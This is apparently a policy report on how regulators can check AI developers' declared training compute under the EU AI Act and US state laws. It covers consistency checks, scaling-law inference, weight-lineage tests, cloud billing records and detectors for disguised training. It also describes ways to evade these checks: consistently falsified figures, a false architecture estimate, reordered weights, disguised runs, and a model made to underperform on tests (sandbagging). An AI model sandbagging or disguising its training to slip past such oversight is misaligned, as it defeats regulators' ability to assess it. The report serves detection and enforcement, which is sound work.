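A downstream company can now complain to the Commission if it thinks its supplier is withholding something the supplier must share. The Commission announced the channel on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes how a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, can complain under Article 89(2). The company explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sets out a reasoned case that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55, attaches any evidence it has, and emails the signed form to the AI Office. It cannot stay anonymous, which may deter a company that depends on the supplier it is complaining about. It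 also cannot use the Office's general complaints tool instead, because that tool does not cover the duties of model providers.

A bare refusal to disclose training compute would make a weak complaint, because Annex XII does not require that figure. These grounds seem stronger:

- the supplier gave a range instead of the number of parameters
- it ignored a request that it had committed to answer under the Code
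- its public summary is missing or leaves out the size of the training data

None of them leads directly to a compute figure, though an exact parameter count would narrow the estimate. A complaint could also give the AI Office a reason to request the full documentation. The modifier may not get a quick result. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office's "first tool of choice" is informal talks with providers, and it turns to formal powers when those are not enough.

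### Distillation without permission

All of these routes assume that the two companies will deal with each other, or at least admit a connection. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

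The Commission's counting rules make no exception for text that a developer obtained in breach of such terms. But by asking for the teacher's active parameter count, the student's developer would in effect admit the breach. The teacher's owner has logs of every request but may not know which accounts belonged to the student's developer.

The missing computation may be small. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 100 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of the European threshold. Adding 10% of the threshold would take 2.5 trillion tokens, which would be hard to extract unnoticed. The Commission's count also leaves out the teacher's training, so a better figure would be little help in judging how capable such a student is.

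The public summary may be more revealing. A developer must name any general-purpose model on the EU market that it used to generate synthetic data, and the European Commission cites distillation as a reason for this rule. A developer that distilled a model without permission must either admit it publicly or file an incomplete summary and risk a fine. In August the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It now also lists summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, and gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness.

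If the AI Office suspected an omission, it could ask the student model's developer which models it used and how many tokens it kept or discarded. It could separately ask the teacher model's owner for the number of active parameters and the logs of suspicious accounts. Neither company would have to see the other's answer.

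## Checking a declared figure

An official who doubts the declared figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP can start with the numbers the company has already had to record. If these look questionable, the official can test the model from outside, hear from people who worked on it, and use the Commission's legal powers to get more records.

### Comparing estimates of the same run

A concordance check compares estimates of the same training run made by different methods. Erben and colleagues would have every provider submit two, one based on its chips and one on its model and data. The Commission's guidelines ask for only one, but an official can calculate others from the documentation form. Suppose the company's form contains these entries, and the official knows that it trained on H100 chips:

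| Entry in the form | Value | Training compute it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Sample task of 100,000 tokens, and number of training tokens | 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP, and 13 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip-days | 230,000 | 7.9 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation |
| Energy used for training | 7.9 gigawatt-hours | 8.0 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation |

The official multiplies the sample task's 100 billion active parameters by 6 and by the number of tokens. For the last row, the official divides the energy by the power each chip draws to find the chip-hours, then continues as in the hardware method. The example assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by the server and cooling.

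All four rows agree, but the figure is still wrong under the Commission's counting rule. The teacher model generated its text using another company's chips and electricity, so none of the rows include its 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A concordance check can catch arithmetic mistakes, but it will miss any activity that every estimate leaves out.

Erben and colleagues suggest the energy estimate because providers already have to document energy consumption, and some also report it for environmental purposes. But the AI Act accepts an estimated energy figure. A provider without a separate electricity meter may have calculated its energy use from its chip-hours, so an official working backward from that figure would only recover the same chip-hours. An electricity bill would be better evidence, although it also covers everything else in the building.

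Energy use is most useful for setting an upper limit on training compute. Ten gigawatt-hours could mean 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation or 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%, so that figure alone cannot show whether the model crossed the threshold. But if a company's whole data centre used only 4 gigawatt-hours during the training period, it could not have performed much more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP there, even at 60% utilisation. The official would have to repeat the calculation for newer chips, which perform more operations per unit of energy.

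#### How large a false figure can pass

Erben and colleagues consider a more than tenfold gap between two estimates implausible, and therefore evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A gap between twofold and tenfold is unusual, but it is only weak evidence of non-compliance.

Suppose the provider's chip records are honest and match the true total, but it understates the number of training tokens to lower the other estimate. How much it can hide depends on the gap the official accepts and on which figure determines the model's class:

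| Largest gap accepted | Highest true total that passes as 10^25 if the lower estimate decides | Highest true total that passes as 10^25 if the geometric mean decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

A provider that trained a model with 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP could submit that figure as its hardware estimate and a false architecture estimate of 3.2 × 10^24. The geometric mean of the two, which the study uses, is just under the 10^25 threshold, and the 9.7-fold gap between them is too small to count as evidence under the tenfold test. An official would surely ask why one estimate is three times the threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommend requesting the inputs behind both estimates when more diligence seems necessary.

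A stricter limit would flag more false figures but also more honest providers. If gaps followed a normal distribution with the average and spread of the 23 pairs of estimates discussed earlier, about a fifth of honest providers would exceed a limit of 2 and about 1% would exceed a limit of 3. These percentages are unreliable because they are based on only 23 pairs. Still, it seems reasonable to ask for an explanation when a gap exceeds 2 and to treat a gap above 3 with suspicion, rather than wait until it reaches 10.

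None of these limits would stop a provider that falsifies everything consistently. If it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but multiplied its reported tokens, chip-days and energy by 0.4, every estimate would come to 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect such fraud, because direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. They suggest that comparing providers could make the check more reliable. But the false figures would keep the same ratios, so the chip-days per token would look normal. The official might notice only that the provider reported surprisingly little training text for a model of that size.

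The declared figure also has to be consistent with facts the provider has already made public. If the provider published the weights of a dense model with 100 billion parameters and stated in its training summary that it used more than 10 trillion tokens, it cannot credibly declare less than 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Inferring compute from performance

Erben and colleagues also suggest using scaling laws in reverse. An official would test the model, infer its prediction error, or loss, from the results, and then infer its compute from the loss. This requires neither the provider's records nor other confidential information, so they see it as a possible spot check on models that providers declare to be clearly below the threshold.

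Reversing a scaling law magnifies errors, however. In the laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss falls very slowly as compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05, so compute ∝ loss^−20

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. An official who underestimates the loss by 1% will therefore overestimate the compute by 22%, and one who underestimates it by 5% will arrive at 2.8 times the true figure.

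The relationship also changes as developers find better methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of data kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

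Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76. If the exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's data, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would imply 37 times as much compute. Some of the improvement must have come from better methods, but an official using the old curve would attribute all of it to compute. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, an explanation that doesn't show how much each contributed.

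Loss can also fail to reflect compute that legally counts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. Reinforcement learning on that scale adds to the cumulative compute total but does not affect a measure of pre-training. He also warns that losses are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on the data it trained on.

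Test results reflect post-training, but they are a poor guide to how much compute it took. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives GPT-5 as an example. Each earlier GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, so extending the trend would have put GPT-5's pre-training at about 10^27 FLOP. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Results can also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up when developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, but an index based on one programming test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

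A curve that links test scores to compute would also go out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model that reaches a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost also depends on chip prices and competition, so the training compute needed for a given score has probably fallen more slowly. If it fell at the same rate, a six-month-old curve would overstate a new model's compute by a factor of 3.6. If efficiency instead doubled every nine months, the slower rate mentioned earlier, the factor would be 1.6.

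These errors mostly make efficient developers look as if they had hidden something. A developer of a distilled model would look even worse, because the student gets much of its ability from a teacher whose training does not count. The check is therefore unsuitable as proof, but an official could use it to decide whom to question. If a model performs far better than its declared compute suggests, the official has a reason to ask which other models its developer used. A developer that expects this check can try to avoid it by making the model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

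### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company that starts from someone else's weights might declare only its own training. Statistical tests can sometimes reveal the original model. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they share a design and have similar abilities. The weights of a modified model usually stay much closer to the original's.

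If an official has both sets of weights, a test could work as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, layer by layer.
2. Shuffle the order of one model's internal units and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times to find out how much similarity arises by chance.

If the real pairing is more similar than all 9,999 shuffled ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 10,000. A developer can try to defeat the test by reordering the units, which does not change the model's answers, so a more robust test has to look for matching units first.

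Without the weights, the official can give both models the same questions and see whether they agree more often than unrelated models do, possibly using the similarity measure proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from the same internet text also tend to agree, and further training changes a model's answers.

Even a test with a low error rate can raise many false alarms when an official compares every pair of models in a large group. Eighty models, about as many as had public training summaries in early December, form 3,160 pairs. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it would raise about 32 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real hidden connections. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the official would expect less than one false alarm. A test with a 1% error rate is therefore useful only when the official already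 suspects a particular pair.

A positive result identifies the upstream model but does not show how much compute its developer used. The test is also of little use for checking the company in the running example, which trained its own model on a teacher's text. The student's weights started as its own random numbers, so they would not resemble the teacher's. Its answers might contain some of the teacher's habits, but it could have learned those from public web pages that quote the teacher, and the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data.

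### Reports from insiders

An employee may know about things these tests can't detect, such as that a manager removed a training run from the records or that the company bought text from a teacher model it never declared. Erben and colleagues would encourage reports from staff at AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's general directive on whistleblower protection to reports of breaches of the Act.

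The AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security, they can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow the progress of their report and answer further questions without giving their names.

Few people at a large company are likely to know the compute total, though. An engineer may know that a cluster ran for an extra month without knowing whether the work was training, failed experiments or safety tests. An anonymous report may also contain details that only a handful of people could have known, which makes it easier to identify whoever wrote it. Many leading developers employ most of their staff outside the EU, where the directive may do little to protect them from retaliation.

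An anonymous report is more useful as a lead than as evidence. If an engineer gives the Office the name and dates of a training job, the Office can ask the provider for that job's records without revealing how it learned of them. The provider can then produce the records, deny that they exist or give an incomplete answer, but it risks a fine if it lies.

### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state what information is required, why, the deadline, and the fines for a false reply. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the request is sent. The scientific panel that advises the Office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

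For the company in the running example, a well-drafted request would ask for:

- both compute counts, with the assumptions behind them
- an export of every job on its training cluster, with chip-hours, including jobs it did not count
- the names of all the models that generated text for it, and the numbers of tokens it kept and discarded
- its invoices for API use

The invoices could settle whether the company used private synthetic data. If it paid for 10 trillion tokens, it cannot claim that it used none. The official would still need to get the teacher model's active parameter count from the model's owner.

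If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may ask for, including the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

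This access would help with several of the earlier checks. The weights give the exact number of parameters and can be compared with those of a suspected original. Training code usually specifies the batch size and the number of steps, which can be multiplied to get the number of tokens. For example, 16 million tokens a step for 800,000 steps comes to 12.8 trillion tokens. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's tests, so the provider would not learn which upstream model the official suspects.

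However, the power covers access to a model, and most evidence about compute concerns a training run that has already ended. The implementing regulation mentions hosting infrastructure but not training clusters, and a provider could argue that old job logs are not part of the model. An official would have a stronger legal basis for requesting the logs as information under Article 91. Neither article allows the Office to search a model provider's premises. Mondaq notes that the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as those built by the provider of the underlying model, but does not list these powers for models.

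#### Fines and the right to reply

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a missing, incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply as for breaching the main duties. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with turnover below €500 million can be fined more than 3% of it.

The Commission can fine a company for a false reply even if it cannot prove the true compute total. It needs to show only that the company negligently or intentionally gave incorrect information, such as a job list with a run missing, and does not have to show that the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP. An honest estimate that was wrong but within the 30% tolerance would be hard to call negligent.

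The provider can see the evidence before the Commission decides. According to the European Commission, it has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, which may include an upstream developer's secret figures. The experts are not allowed to work for the provider or pass the figures on, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but an upstream developer may still be reluctant to let a competitor's advisers see its figures. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

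The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if a risk of serious damage makes the matter urgent. A doubtful compute figure alone would rarely meet that condition.

The AI Office has limited capacity for such investigations. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. It can also call on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers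 with the most capable models. That is sensible for safety, but it would give low priority to investigating providers that place themselves just below the threshold.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to both Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, and Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong because two news outlets covered the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview quoted in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

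The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Some providers received no request because the Office had already been in close contact with them.

The requests covered two subjects, as a Commission spokesman explained in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026):

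- **Safety and security.** The Office asked how developers protect their models and buildings, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release.
- **Copyright.** The Office asked companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. The Office must therefore have had some idea which providers those were. It may have relied on the providers' own notifications. If so, a provider that had wrongly placed itself below the threshold would have received the shorter list of questions. Mätzler adds that the Office expected providers to have already checked the criteria for systemic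 risk.

According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not require a second request. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October, and notes that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

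### Enforcers in California and New York

The AI laws in the two American states provide weaker tools, but the states' attorneys general also have the general investigative powers of their office.

| | European Commission | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Getting documents | Requests under Article 91 | General power to issue subpoenas | General power to issue subpoenas; the office also decides what the disclosure statement must contain |
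| Examining the model | Yes, including weights and source code | No specific power in SB 53 | No specific power apparent in the RAISE Act |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

An American investigator may find it easier to get evidence from third parties. Article 91 applies to the provider of the model concerned, while a subpoena can generally also go to others, such as the upstream developer or a company that sold the training text. Many of these companies are based in California.

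Neither state routinely receives a compute figure that an investigator could show to be false. If a company has not published a safety framework, the Attorney General has to prove that it was a frontier developer, meaning that it used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations. The company's planning documents could be the best evidence, because the acts also cover a developer that has started training with that intention. A compute figure in New York's disclosure statement would make it easier to prove that a company was a frontier developer.

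### What outside auditors could add

An auditor who works inside a company can examine original records that the company would otherwise summarise for a regulator. To check compute, the auditor could compare the list of training jobs with payments for chips and electricity, and ask the engineers what any jobs that the company labelled as research were for.

The auditor can check a sample of jobs instead of every job, but should sample by chip-hours. Suppose a company ran 5,000 jobs and wrongly excluded a single large one that took 20% of all chip-hours. A random sample of 200 jobs would have only a 4% chance of including it. If the auditor instead picks 10 chip-hours at random and looks up the job each belonged to, the chance is 89%.

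METR's recent review of Anthropic shows what a company may be willing to share. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. The review was about the speed of AI development, so it is not a precedent for auditing a compute total. Redaction would matter less in a compute audit, because an auditor could confirm that a total is above or below a threshold without publishing the number.

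Whoever pays the auditor may influence the result. When the European Commission appoints its own experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. An auditor hired by a developer might therefore struggle to qualify as the Commission's expert on that developer.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. It is unclear whether the auditors will examine training compute. If they do, they would be most useful for checking the size of very large training runs and how the companies count synthetic data.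 They would be less useful for finding developers just below a threshold, because companies with this much computing power have little chance of keeping their main models under 10^25 FLOP.

Auditors also depend on the company to show them all its accounts. If it trained a model through a subsidiary they do not know about, the jobs and payments they examine could match but leave out that training.

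## Using compute providers' records and finding undeclared training

Even if a developer hides a subsidiary's training run from its auditors, the company that rented out the chips has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use such records to check developers' reports. The proposal would give compute providers a role like that of banks, which must know their customers, keep records and sometimes refuse service.

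### What compute providers already record

Providers collect much of the relevant information anyway, to bill customers and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues pieced together what they hold from published privacy policies and interviews:

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
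| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine activity | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | As above |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Does not apply |

The billing record is the most useful for calculating total compute, because the provider's own systems produce it and the customer would complain if it were too high. Records of how the machines are connected also help show whether they could train a single large model, because 4,000 chips on one fast network can do so, while the same number scattered in small groups probably cannot.

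### An upper bound on a customer's training

The simplest upper bound comes from the hardware method, assuming every rented chip ran at its peak speed. Nothing the customer ran on those chips can have used more operations than that.

The company in the running example declared 230,000 chip-days on H100s. Suppose its provider's bills show 4,000 H100s for 80 days, which is 320,000 chip-days:

320,000 × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

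No real run achieves peak speed. At 60% utilisation, the top of the normal range, the figure is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 40% it is 1.1 × 10^25. The company could still have stayed under the European threshold if it spent part of the time on safety tests, failed experiments or answering users' questions. But 90,000 chip-days remain unexplained. At 40% utilisation they amount to about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take the declared 8 × 10^24 over the threshold, so an official has good reason to ask what they were used for.

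A low upper bound on a customer's compute is more conclusive than a high one. Performing 10^25 FLOP takes 117,000 H100 chip-days at full speed, so a customer billed for fewer chip-days cannot have reached the threshold on those chips. If the customer may have trained with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, the figure drops to about 58,500.

Heim and colleagues similarly estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. At the H100's usual peak speed, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that used the 60,000 figure to decide which customers to watch would miss some that could cross the threshold.

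Providers can tighten the bound with measurements from the machines, such as the chips' instruction counts or the amount of data moving through their memory. These measurements still include operations that contributed nothing to the trained model, so the result remains an upper bound.

### Telling training from other work

To narrow the bound further, a provider has to know which jobs were training. When many chips train a model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results in a regular cycle, about once a second. Their activity is less regular when they answer users' requests. Heim and colleagues list other signs of a large training run, including steady use of tens of thousands of chips and little traffic with the outside internet.

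By 2024, classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. That accuracy probably would not hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three studies from 2026 also tested training that someone had tried to disguise:

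- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, over 1,404 runs on nine chip models.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

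| Method | Main result | Hardest disguised training | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% detected | No more than eight chips at once; needs counters that nobody has tampered with |
| Probe on the power cable | 97% accuracy at separating training, other AI work and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip; needs physical access |
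| Data-centre power meter | At least 96% of undisguised training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms | Simulated data; other equipment with a regular cycle also triggers it |

The counters work well when a provider is checking its tenants, because the provider controls the system that reads them. They are much less trustworthy when the chips' operator is itself under suspicion. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could invent the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. A regulator's own probe or meter avoids this problem, and signed hardware logs might too.

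Disguising a run is also expensive. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective method that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, so hiding it would cost another $13 million if the 93% figure held at that scale.

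False alarms may be the greater practical difficulty. At the rate Rahman and Tajdari report, a provider that checked 1,000 ordinary jobs would wrongly flag about 31. But their classifier uses half a minute of activity at a time, and a large training run lasts weeks, so the provider could wait for repeated flags. This would remove random errors, but a legitimate job with a rhythm like training's would still be flagged repeatedly.

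Even a perfect classifier would not produce the legal total, because it would exclude text generation, even though the European Commission counts the generation of private synthetic data, and would include failed experiments, which the Commission exempts. Officials can use classification to decide which jobs to ask about, but the developer still has to explain what each one was for.

### Identifying large customers

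All of this assumes that the official already knows which developer to check. If a developer has declared nothing, the official first has to find out who had enough chips to train a model above the threshold.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest adapting the identity checks that banks perform. Before a customer could use more than a set amount of compute, the provider would have to establish:

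- the company's legal identity, its directors and senior managers
- its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25%
- the general purpose of the computing, and anyone to whom the customer sublets it

The provider would convert chip-hours into operations and keep a running total, because a customer can start small and buy more later. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and keep records on the rest.

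In the EU, an official could compare a list of compute providers' large customers with the list of developers that have notified the Commission. A company that appears only on the first list may have a lawful explanation, such as forecasting the weather, running a finished model or training one that it will never offer in the EU. But the comparison would give the AI Office a manageable number of companies to ask.

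Banking history suggests that such a scheme needs real penalties. American banks had to report large transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Evasion by customers also rose sharply, and some split their payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to be much less burdensome than the banking rules because it would cover so few customers. That was a fair assumption in 2023 for a threshold at the level of GPT-4, but it is weaker for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which more developers can afford to cross each year.

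### Registers of clusters and chips

Identity checks miss companies that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also map large clusters and their owners, using public announcements, reporting duties and, as a last resort, satellite images and other monitoring. Regulators can learn a lot about the biggest companies from public sources. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

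The usefulness of a cluster register depends heavily on the minimum size it covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the minimum at a theoretical 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size can reach the European threshold in a little over three weeks, so a European register with the American minimum would miss many of the clusters regulators needed to find.

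Sales records could fill some of the gaps, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and their main components. Erben and colleagues propose that chip vendors disclose large sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much can be learned from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a regulator with access to confidential sales data could do better.

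Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 50% utilisation, 2,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in just under four months, so searching for buildings cannot rule out undeclared runs at that threshold.

The AI Office has an easier starting point than the inspectors of an international treaty, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. A developer can hardly hide a model it is trying to sell, even if it can hide the data centre where the model was trained. The Office can therefore start with the models on offer and ask what compute was used to train them. The main exception is models that a company uses only internally.

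### What became of the American rules

The United States went furthest towards making compute providers report, but dropped the effort before most of it took effect.

| Measure | Who would report what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers: models above 10^26 operations. Cluster owners: the location and size of large clusters. Cloud companies: foreign customers training very capable models | Revoked in January 2025 |
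| Customer identification rule, proposed January 2024 | US cloud companies: certain large AI training by foreign customers, whose identities they would have to verify | No final rule apparent |
| Developer and cluster reporting rule, proposed September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners: activities and plans, every quarter | No final rule apparent |

The identification rule would also have required cloud companies to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* explains that the rule drew partly on a January 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. Revoking Executive Order 14110 therefore removed only part of the rule's basis. The proposal covered every foreign customer, however small, and critics objected to its effects on privacy and on American cloud companies' competitiveness.

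In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposed reporting rule, which would have required reports on development, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. Companies would have had to describe their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal kept the order's limit on cluster speed but raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

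Covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. These confirmations would have been valuable because an investigator can test a signed statement that a company trained nothing above the threshold, but can learn little from the absence of a report.

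AGORA lists the reporting rule as unfinished, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the identification rule the same way. These entries are based on copies of the documents from November 2024 and March 2025, so they are weak evidence of the rules' current status. Still, no final version of either rule appears to have come out since, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has formally withdrawn them.

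Before the order ended, major developers and compute providers had answered the department's first mandatory survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes from the order that reporting by cloud companies is feasible. A survey of cooperative companies is weak evidence for that, and Ansari accepts that nobody tested the accuracy of such reports against a company trying to deceive. Ansari also finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to verify reported compute.

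Export licences could have provided another record of who buys chips, but the US government has abandoned two broad schemes. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before the rule was due to take effect, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the government withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Narrower controls are still in effect, including a separate Due Diligence Rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

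### Where providers' records fall short

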